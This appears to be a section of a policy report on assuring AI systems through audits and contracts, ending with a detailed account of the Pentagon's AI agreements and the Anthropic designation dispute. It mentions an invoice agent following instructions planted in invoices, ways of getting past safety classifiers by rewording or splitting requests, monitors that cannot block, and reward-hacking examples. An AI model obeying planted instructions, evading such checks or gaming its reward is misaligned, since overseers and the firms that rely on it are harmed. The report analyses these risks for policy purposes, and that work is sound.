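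Gujarat's old rules resemble the safeguards that lawmakers are now introducing for AI, such as California's register of auditors. False reporting was routine in Gujarat, which is a reason to doubt that registration will be enough, though California's regulators may enforce their rules more actively.

Random rechecks could work for some AI audits. If an auditor invented the results of 15 audits, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being rechecked, the auditor would escape every recheck about 3.5 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁵). For the invoice agent, a second examiner could rerun the test on 600 of the 3,000 invoices, using the same version of the software. A judgement about whether a developer's managers take safety seriously would be harder to recheck, because two honest auditors might disagree.

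Random assignment would be harder still. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, all able to take the same standard measurements. Few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and developers would object to sharing their secrets with a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund seems easier, because developers could pay into it without choosing who received the money. But if they could still pick their auditors, lenient ones would keep getting more work.

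### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has required audits of one kind of AI since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias at least once a year, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

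impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants. The study's main weakness is that an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no summary on its website is breaking the law, using no tool the law covers, or interpreting the law's definition in its own favour. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify.

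Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, predict that companies will use the same kind of gap in the EU's AI Act. A company could add a person who nominally makes the final decision and then argue that its software falls outside the Act. The person may just follow the software's advice, so the risk would be much the same. The paper offers little direct evidence of this behaviour because the Act is so new.

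Employers also have a reason not to publish poor results. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a company that documents a weakness gives evidence to people who might sue it, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids that risk. An employer may therefore prefer risking a modest fine to publicly recording that its software favours men.

The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them, so they are unlikely to complain.

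The Comptroller's review identified 17 potential violations among a small group of companies. Neither that review nor the student survey measured whether audited tools treat applicants more fairly than unaudited ones, so Local Law 144 provides evidence about compliance with an audit rule but almost none about how the tools behave.

### Strictness and the supply of applicants

The evidence favours schemes in which the examined company doesn't choose the auditor or set the fee, someone else repeats a random share of the auditor's work, and a regulator or buyer acts on bad results. Only the Gujarat trial tested these features experimentally, and it tested them together. The evidence is weaker for having examiners check a company's conduct themselves instead of accepting its description, because it rests on TRUSTe's poor record and BBBOnLine's slightly better one. Opening designs to outside experts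 would probably help with flaws like ROCA, though one example isn't enough to tell by how much.

Voluntary schemes with these features may attract few participants. BBBOnLine's privacy programme had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications when Edelman wrote, and it soon closed to new applicants. The "market for lemons" problem applies to audits too, if customers can't tell a strict one from a lenient one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

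Compulsory audits solve this only if companies can't classify themselves as exempt and someone checks that they comply. Even in Gujarat, where factories that failed to submit an audit risked closure, about 30 per cent submitted none in a typical year, some because they claimed to be exempt. A large buyer may have more success than a city with a vague law. St. James's Place could name the certificate it wanted and knew exactly which businesses had to get it. The invoice firm is probably too small to impose such terms alone, but a bank or government department that uses the same vendor could require an audit by an auditor the vendor didn't choose, and the firm could ask to see the report.

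## How a contract gives assurance, and when it does not

A bank that wants an independent audit of its invoice vendor will normally require one in the contract. The contract can also cover the agent's behaviour directly, by making the vendor promise accurate payments and compensate the bank when the agent gets one wrong. How much assurance this promise gives the bank depends on its wording and on what would happen if the vendor broke it.

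### Terms that matter in an AI contract

In a contract for the invoice agent, seven kinds of term do most of the work:

- A warranty is a promise that something is or will be true, such as "the vendor will test every new model on 3,000 invoices before the customer's agent uses it".
- A use restriction forbids certain uses of the system. The vendor might forbid the firm to run its payroll through the agent.
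- An audit right lets the firm, or an examiner it appoints, inspect the vendor's records and test the agent.
- An incident notice clause obliges the vendor to report failures or important changes within a set time.
- An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular kind of loss, often including claims that other people bring against the firm.
- A liability cap limits how much a party must pay after a breach.
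- A termination clause sets out when a party can end the contract and who pays for the move to another supplier.

The terms depend on each other. Without an audit right, the firm may be unable to prove that the vendor broke a warranty. An indemnity for a million dollars is worth only $100,000 if the contract caps liability at $100,000 and doesn't exempt the indemnity.

In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, introduced a clause for language model purchases that includes several of these terms. The government may run its own automated tests of a model and suspend its use at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its output worse. According to *GSA Releases Final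 Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and the clause overrides any conflicting click-through terms.

Even a short notice period can be expensive. The invoice agent pays about $80,000 each working day (all figures for the firm and its vendor are invented). If the vendor has seven calendar days to report a weakened safeguard, the agent could pay out about $400,000 over five working days before the firm hears about it.

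### From a breach to a remedy

Suppose the vendor switches to a new model every month and skips the promised tests. That saves it 36,000 tests a year. At two minutes each, they would take 1,200 hours to check, which would cost $60,000 at $50 an hour. One of the untested models follows instructions planted in invoices. The firm has no list of approved accounts, so in the worst case a fraudster diverts every payment for a month, about $1.67 million.

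The firm will notice the missing money when its suppliers complain, but it also has to discover that the vendor skipped the tests. If no money had gone missing, the firm might never have asked whether the tests were done.

The customer then has to prove the breach. A supplier's complaint is good evidence that a payment went to the wrong account, but it doesn't show whether the vendor tested the system. The vendor holds the test records, and Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, note that a customer may be unable to get complete information from an AI vendor because of intellectual property, security concerns or weak contractual rights. A right to audit the vendor helps only if the vendor kept the records.

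The vendor will probably dispute the claim. It could blame the fraudster, or argue that the tests would have missed the fault anyway. If the firm relies on an indemnity, the vendor may look for a condition the firm failed to meet. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* gives the example of a duty to follow the product instructions exactly.

If the firm wins, it can get money up to the cap and may be able to end the contract. A court might order the vendor to run its tests in future, but that won't recover what the fraudster has already moved abroad. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, complains that contracts in general compensate a customer only after the damage is done.

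A claim can fail at any of these steps, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If the firm has a 75 per cent chance of discovering the breach, a 50 per cent chance of then finding the evidence and an 80 per cent chance of then winning the dispute, its claim has a 30 per cent chance of success.

### When keeping a promise pays

A vendor that cares only about money will compare what it saves by breaking a promise with what it expects to pay for doing so. Let S be the saving, p the chance that the customer catches the vendor and proves the breach, L the customer's loss, C the liability cap and A the vendor's assets. The vendor never pays more than the smallest of the last three, so the promise is self-enforcing when

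S ≤ p × min(L, C, A).

If the vendor's liability is capped at $100,000, a year's fees, it expects to pay 30 per cent of that, or $30,000. Skipping the tests saves it $60,000, so it gains $30,000 by breaching the contract. If there is no cap and the vendor has enough assets to cover the damages, it expects to pay about $500,000, and running the tests would cost it far less.

| Situation | Most the vendor could pay | Expected cost of breach | Does a $60,000 saving make breach pay? |
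|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $100,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Cap of $200,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 | Breaks even |
| No cap, ample assets | $1.67 million | $500,000 | No |
| No cap, assets of $150,000 | $150,000 | $45,000 | Yes |

In the last case, the firm gains little from negotiating unlimited liability, because the vendor would go bankrupt before paying in full. Honigman's *AI insurance gap* advises customers to check that there is money behind an indemnity and that the vendor's insurance would cover an AI claim.

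Better evidence can have the same effect as a higher cap. If an audit right let the firm prove any breach it discovered, p would rise from 30 to 60 per cent, and the vendor would break even with the $100,000 cap still in place. A small vendor may accept an audit right more readily than a higher cap.

The figures in the table apply if skipping the tests is certain to cause the loss. If the chance were only one in ten, the expected cost with no cap would fall from $500,000 to $50,000, and breach would again be profitable. Contracts therefore do little to deter neglect of precautions against rare disasters, even very large ones.

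The condition is too pessimistic in other ways. If fifty customers rely on the same tests, the vendor saves $60,000 once but risks fifty claims. Courts in some places will not apply a cap to a deliberate breach, though the firm would have to prove the breach was deliberate. A firm that feels cheated can also take its business elsewhere without proving anything. If losing the firm would cost the vendor $100,000 in future profit, a 75 per cent chance of discovery costs it $75,000 on average, more than the $60,000 it saves.

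The condition also applies only when a vendor consciously weighs whether to breach the contract. Many breaches are mistakes, such as when a vendor doesn't know its tests are broken.

### What the parties know and what a court can establish

The gap between discovering a breach and proving it is central to the theory of incomplete contracts, for which the economist Oliver Hart shared a Nobel prize in 2016. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) list the reasons why real contracts fall short in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. People can't foresee everything, drafting and enforcement cost money, and sometimes a party keeps quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal information.

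Contracts leave out some things that both parties can see because no court could verify them at reasonable cost. After a year of weekly calls, the firm's finance director may know as well as the vendor does that the vendor has put its weakest engineers on the account. But a term such as "the vendor will assign good engineers" would be hopeless to argue over in court.

Careful drafting can sometimes turn a vague promise into one that a court can check. Suppose the vendor warrants an error rate of no more than one in a thousand, and the firm finds five wrong payments among its 2,500 invoices in a quarter. The vendor can plausibly reply that the true rate is within the limit and the quarter was unlucky, because an agent with exactly the warranted rate makes five or more errors in about one quarter in nine. If the vendor had instead promised no more than four wrong payments a quarter, the firm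 would only have to count them.

Hart asks who gets to make the decisions that a contract doesn't cover. In the early models that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, control of an asset should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter more to the value the two parties produce together. The GSA clause contains something similar. According to Will, an earlier draft let the government suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which could lead to disputes over what counts as satisfactory. The final version lets the government suspend the model at any time, so an official who has lost confidence in it doesn't have to prove anything. The invoice firm could ask for the same right, which would probably be more valuable to it than more warranties.

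Measurable promises can also do harm by drawing effort away from work that isn't measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect what the tests don't cover. If the firm paid the vendor a bonus for speed, the vendor might well tune the agent to approve invoices that a careful clerk would query.

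### The robot and the vase

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, use this theory to explain why AI systems do things their designers did not want. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores the system's actions, and training pushes the system towards high scores. They compare the reward function to a contract. They consider some misspecification unavoidable because designers, like lawyers, cannot list every circumstance. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which the system earned points by circling endlessly and never finished the race.

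Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round the vase, because she knows that her employer could charge her for it or fire her, and she might feel guilty. In effect, her contract has an extra term, supplied by courts, customs and conscience. People can rely on incomplete contracts because they expect these outside norms to fill the gaps fairly predictably.

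Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need to draw on such norms too. They don't think designers can simply write the norms in, because the right action depends on the setting. For example, most people would accept a broken vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients.

Since 2018, language models have learned a great deal about human norms from text, and a current model would very likely steer around the vase. The analogy is weaker on sanctions. The worker can lose wages and reputation, but the invoice agent has neither, so when a court fills a gap in the firm's contract, the vendor bears the cost. The ruling affects the agent only if the vendor changes it in response.

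### What AI vendors promise

AI vendors promise less than other software vendors, according to data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares TermScout's sample of AI contracts with ordinary contracts for online software.

| Term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
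| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |

The large difference between AI and ordinary software contracts is in the warranties. Caps are nearly as common in ordinary software. Mack writes that AI vendors often set theirs below industry norms, but the figures show only how many contracts have a cap. Mack also doesn't give the number of AI contracts in the sample. A third of the AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, which would not help a firm that had lost money to a fraudster.

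Vendors who say AI is too unpredictable for firm warranties have a fair reason not to promise perfect output, but unpredictability doesn't explain a refusal to promise a maximum number of errors or to promise testing. The National Law Review suggests that if a vendor won't indemnify a customer for inaccurate outputs, the customer should use that refusal as leverage to negotiate for error detection or human review. For the invoice firm, that could be a better deal than an indemnity.

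Standard terms offer even less assurance. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the November 2025 consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None promised any level of performance or accuracy, even to paying users. All six let the provider change the service without notice and made the user liable for what the model produced. Pandit and colleagues think such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, which can protect an individual but would seldom help a business. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a study of five providers, likewise concludes that companies are shifting accountability onto users.

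*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) found much the same in the terms of nine AI coding tools, some of which can act on their own. Several require the user to indemnify the provider. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI indemnifies business customers against some claims about output, but not if they switched off or ignored the relevant safety features. That condition seems reasonable, since it gives customers a reason to leave the safeguards on.

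Large customers can negotiate liability caps. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), which covers technology contracts from before the current AI boom, found a second, usually higher, cap for particular claims in over 32 per cent of negotiated agreements, compared with about 6 per cent of vendors' standard forms. It advised customers not to waste effort seeking unlimited liability, and vendors not to insist on a cap below twelve months' fees. In the invoice example, a cap of twelve months' fees is $100,000, which makes breach profitable. A second cap of $500,000 for misdirected payments would make it unprofitable.

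### Promises along a supply chain

The invoice vendor rents its model from a developer, so the firm depends on a company with which it has no contract. Suppose the vendor pays the developer $20,000 a year and the developer caps its liability at that amount. If a fault in the model costs the firm $1.67 million, the firm can recover at most $100,000 from the vendor, and the vendor can recover at most $20,000 from the developer. The developer then bears about 1 per cent of the loss, even though its model caused it. The suppliers can't claim against the vendor or the developer, although the firm still owes them for their goods.

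Each link in the chain also delays notices. If the developer has seven days to tell the vendor about a weakened safeguard, and the vendor has another seven to tell the firm, $800,000 in payments could go out before the firm finds out.

A buyer with enough power can require its supplier to impose the same terms on subcontractors. The GSA clause requires this for subcontractors that work on a model handling government data, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that contractors must document this with records of their own checks and attestations from the subcontractors. These attestations are signed statements, not the hardware reports also called attestations, so they are further promises. The contractor need only use "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors, and the agency may have trouble proving that the contractor didn't.

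### A deletion certificate and a faulty report

Facebook's dealings with Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, are a case of a written promise that nobody checked. The academic Aleksandr Kogan built a Facebook app that collected data on its users and their friends, up to 87 million people, and passed some of it to the consultancy's parent group. When Facebook learned of this in 2015, it removed the app and required everyone involved to certify that they had destroyed the data. According to Facebook (2018), they all certified this. In March 2018 Facebook received reports that some of the data still existed, and only then suspended Cambridge Analytica.

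Pinsent Masons reported that the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found Facebook had done too little after December 2015 to make sure that those who still held the data deleted it. The ICO also gave Facebook no credit for its contracts. Edwin Coe's *The long arm of data privacy* explains that the ICO thought it irrelevant that the app had broken Facebook's terms and a specific undertaking, because Facebook had not done enough to check. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000. Facebook appealed, and the two sides reached an agreement in 2019, as the ICO (2019) announced.

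The contract fell far short of the deterrence condition. Without inspection, the chance of proving a breach was close to zero for more than two years. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Cambridge Analytica then filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint against it, so the promisor's assets were gone too. Facebook also had a mechanism available. The complaint, FTC (2019), records that Facebook announced a change in April 2014 that stopped apps from collecting data about users' friends, but gave existing apps, including Kogan's, another year.

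A contract gave the client some redress in an Australian case in 2025. The consultancy Deloitte had written a report on the welfare system for a government department, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

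That took only about three months from publication, largely because the breach was easy to prove. The report was public, and anyone could look up a reference and find that it did not exist. But the department was lucky that the breach was discovered, and the refund covered only part of the price. If officials had acted on a false citation, the size of the refund would not have reflected the damage. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) argues that parties need to agree on who bears this risk, especially when a supplier uses AI to produce the work itself, as Deloitte did.

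### Licences for models that anyone can download

The most public disputes over use restrictions have been about AI companies' agreements with the Pentagon, but the licences of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often restrict use too. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, has long come with a list of forbidden uses.

Licence restrictions on released model weights are very hard to enforce. A company that rents out a model can watch for misuse and close the user's account, but a developer that has released the weights doesn't know who is running them and can't take them back. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the developer may have no claim against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

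In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company said the work was unauthorised, but it had no obvious way to stop it. The use became known because the researchers published a paper about it, which a more secretive user would not do.

Restrictions also get lost as developers build on each other's work. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), James Jewitt and colleagues traced models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, into software projects. They found that 35.5 per cent of these moves replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one. A project that drops a restriction may still do nothing it forbade, and most of these projects are probably harmless, but the next user may never learn that the restriction existed.

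No developer appears to have sued anyone for using an open-weight model in a way its licence forbids. These licences may still influence large companies, which have lawyers who read them and a lot to lose from a public breach. The licences offer little assurance about anyone who is determined to misuse a model and has no reputation to protect.

### What only a contract can do

No monitor can enforce "pay only what is truly owed", but a contract can make the vendor liable for some payments that break this rule. If a supplier sent empty boxes, a court can hear from the warehouse worker months later and decide whether the vendor should have spotted the fraud. Contracts can also require reasonable care, honest answers to questions and help in tracing lost money. The GSA clause, for instance, requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and have it disclose uncertainty. A breach of such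 duties is hard to prove, but engineers cannot build them into the system.

Courts sometimes hold very large companies to their word. Sweeney supports her complaint about contracts with the example of a database supplier, Oracle, that in 2011 stopped developing software for a type of server on which many companies depended. Those customers had little recourse, but Hewlett-Packard, which made the servers, had a promise from Oracle to continue. In 2012 a court ordered Oracle to keep that promise, and in 2016 a jury awarded Hewlett-Packard's successor $3 billion. Enforcing the promise took five years and legal fees that the invoice firm couldn't afford.

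The firm's most likely losses are also much smaller than a month of diverted payments. If the agent sends one payment in a thousand to the wrong account, the firm loses $20,000 a year. An indemnity for misdirected payments would cover that in full even with a $100,000 cap, and the firm could prove each loss from its own bank statements.

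## Contract terms and technical safeguards in the Pentagon's AI agreements

The invoice firm can find a wrong payment in its own bank statements, but a company that sells AI to the US military may have no comparable way to learn that its customer has broken the contract. The most important promise in these agreements is the Pentagon's promise not to use a model for certain purposes. The vendor relies on that promise, and so do Americans whose data a military agency might search, though they aren't parties to the agreement and can't enforce it.

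### From prototypes to "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype AI tools for work ranging from combat to logistics. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The military was already using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

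Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see the military's prompts, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in a later lawsuit. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. In terms of the deterrence condition in the previous section, Anthropic's chance of discovering and proving a breach was close to zero unless someone inside the government or a contractor told it.

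At that time the Pentagon did not treat the prohibitions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. But in autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit all lawful uses. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the current title for the defence secretary), made this a general policy in a memo that required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

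Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans, so a promise to obey the law would not protect them enough.

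On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no statutory basis.

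### OpenAI's agreement and Google's

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are close to Anthropic's, but the contract words them differently. It permits "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this clause does not apply where none of them requires it.

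OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not widen its permissions by rewriting a policy. The clauses OpenAI published only partly support this. They cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but they contain no general statement that later changes don't count. Such a statement could be elsewhere in the contract.

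The original surveillance clause prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After protests from users and from employees of OpenAI and Google, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended it on 2 March. The new text bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. The mention of purchased data is probably the most valuable addition, because US agencies have bought data that they would otherwise have needed a warrant to collect. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

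Tillipman (2026), a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, examines the amendment in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. The new text opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which she reads as tying the ban to laws that the Pentagon interprets. She also thinks the word "intentionally" could defeat the prohibition. If an analyst asked the system to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer profiled 200 Americans, the Pentagon could say it had never intended to watch them. The published clauses don't define surveillance in a way that settles whether this would be prohibited.

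In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks, and accepted that it has no veto over how the government uses its models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Explicit bans on two uses | Lawful uses only, plus limits mostly tied to existing law and policy | No veto for Google |
| Technical controls | None that Anthropic could operate after delivery | Cloud-only deployment and safety software that OpenAI runs | Filters that Google adjusts on request |
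| Who decides if they disagree | Anthropic claimed the final say on two uses | Unclear | The government |

### What OpenAI's safeguards can rule out

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it doesn't depend on the contract alone. It deploys its models only through the cloud, runs its own "safety stack" (software that screens a model's inputs and outputs), and has security-cleared staff working with the government. It says it is confident that the Pentagon cannot use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Of these safeguards, only the cloud deployment comes close to supporting that claim.

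Cloud-only deployment is a built-in constraint. If the Pentagon never receives a copy of the model, it can't install one on a drone, whatever the model or its users decide. A drone that has lost its radio link could not use the model. OpenAI concludes that fully autonomous weapons are impossible under the agreement because they would need a model on the device. But a weapon that stays connected could in principle receive instructions from a model in a data centre. Military software can also use a model to choose targets without putting it on a weapon. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign through a system made by Palantir, a defence software company. Cloud deployment therefore rules out only weapons that carry the model on board, and other safeguards have to cover connected weapons and target selection.

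Cloud deployment does less to prevent surveillance, which is mostly office work that people can do over a network connection. To prevent it, OpenAI relies on classifiers, which are models that judge whether a request or an answer falls into a forbidden category, and on refusals that it trained into the main model and promises not to remove. Both are learned tendencies, so an official might get past them by rewording a request or splitting a forbidden task into several innocent-looking ones.

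Even a system that understood every prompt perfectly might not be able to tell whether a request was legitimate. A request to match a list of phone numbers with travel records might look the same whether the numbers belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters, and whether or not a court has approved the search. OpenAI could block all such requests, but it would then also block legitimate intelligence work.

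The cleared staff could help with such cases, because they can ask what a request is for. How much they help depends on how many requests they see and whether they can stop one. OpenAI describes them as "in the loop" but does not say they can block an operation. According to Tillipman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees soon after the deal, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

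OpenAI's arrangement still seems stronger than Anthropic's for detecting forbidden uses. A company that runs the safety software has some chance of noticing them, whereas Anthropic had to wait for someone to tell it. OpenAI's own comparison deserves limited weight because the company was defending a deal that Altman later called "rushed", but Lin's account of Claude Gov supports it on detection.

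### Remedies that arrive too late

Tillipman's main argument is that agreements between the government and individual companies are a poor way to regulate military AI, however well drafted. They bind only the companies that sign, and officials can renegotiate them without public debate. They also give a vendor little power when it thinks the government has broken a promise.

The government initially decides what "lawful" means. If a Pentagon lawyer concludes that a new kind of data search is legal and OpenAI's lawyers disagree, the search can go ahead while they argue. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company in a dispute must usually keep supplying the product and seek compensation later, normally in money. This is reasonable for late deliveries, but paying OpenAI does not help the people whose records an agency has searched.

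The AI agreements may not even provide that much. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an "Other Transaction", a flexible form of contract exempt from most federal procurement rules. The usual disputes procedure does not apply to these agreements, so a company has only the remedies it negotiated. If a model reaches the military through another contractor's product, as Claude did, a commercial agreement between the two companies may determine the developer's rights.

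OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Tillipman objects that termination withdraws the whole system, including its legitimate uses, and comes only after the forbidden use has happened. The government may also block termination. She cites another Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. Lin's order lends this some support, because it treats as undisputed an account of the 24 February meeting in which Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

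Tillipman thinks OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in its agreement, at least on paper, because technical safeguards can stop a forbidden use before it happens.

### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

The contract permits all lawful uses, but it also lets OpenAI run its own safety software. Tillipman says the published terms don't establish which provision prevails if the software blocks a lawful use.

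Such conflicts are almost certain, because no classifier is perfect. In a hypothetical example, suppose the Pentagon sends 100,000 requests a day, of which 20 break the agreement, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly blocking one lawful request in a thousand. It would stop 19 forbidden requests and about 100 lawful ones every day. About five of every six blocked requests would be lawful, so officers would have good reason to complain about the classifier even though it was working well.

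A mild conflict of this kind had already happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Both sides wanted the same thing in that case, but a disagreement about whether a search counted as mass surveillance would be much harder to settle.

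Hegseth's January memo suggests that the Pentagon would reject safeguards that limit lawful military uses. It requires "any lawful use" terms and tells officials to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering filters and refusals as well as contract terms. Altman seemed to accept that OpenAI would need some goodwill from the government to keep its safeguards. He told employees he hoped its models would be good enough for the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

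Google's reported terms resolve the question in the government's favour, because the company must adjust its filters on request. Such filters can still catch careless or unauthorised uses by individual staff. But they provide little assurance against a decision by the Pentagon itself, which can have them loosened. Similarly, a list of approved accounts would give the invoice firm little protection if a fraudster could have the payment service add an account to it.

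### The vendor as a risk

The Pentagon also relies on these systems and has its own reasons to worry about a vendor's safeguards. A firm would hesitate to buy an invoice agent if the vendor could switch it off whenever it disapproved of a supplier. In a military operation, a system that stopped working at the wrong moment could get people killed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position, argues that a vendor of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

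Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the designation, cited two episodes. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin noted that Michael had identified no attempt to stop it.

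Michael also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has it, and the government did not rebut this evidence in the California case. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before they use it. Testing might not reveal a fault designed to appear only in rare circumstances, because the tests may not include those circumstances. But this is a risk with any vendor's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

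OpenAI appears to have more power to interfere with a system in use than Anthropic had, because it runs the safety software and can update the classifiers at any time. Tillipman suggests that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk that a vendor would disable a system during an operation. That may describe what the Pentagon believed or the terms of the contract, but the technical arrangement makes interference easier. The difference that mattered to the Pentagon was probably who had the final say, since Anthropic insisted on deciding two questions itself and OpenAI agreed to limits based on the law.

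### Two courts, two statutes

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts reviewed the decision. On 27 August 2026 Lin set aside the designation made under the narrower law, passed in 2010. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she held that this means covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

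Lin relied partly on evidence that officials had not behaved as though they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security only days before calling it a risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could have chosen another vendor, but she objected to the much broader punishment.

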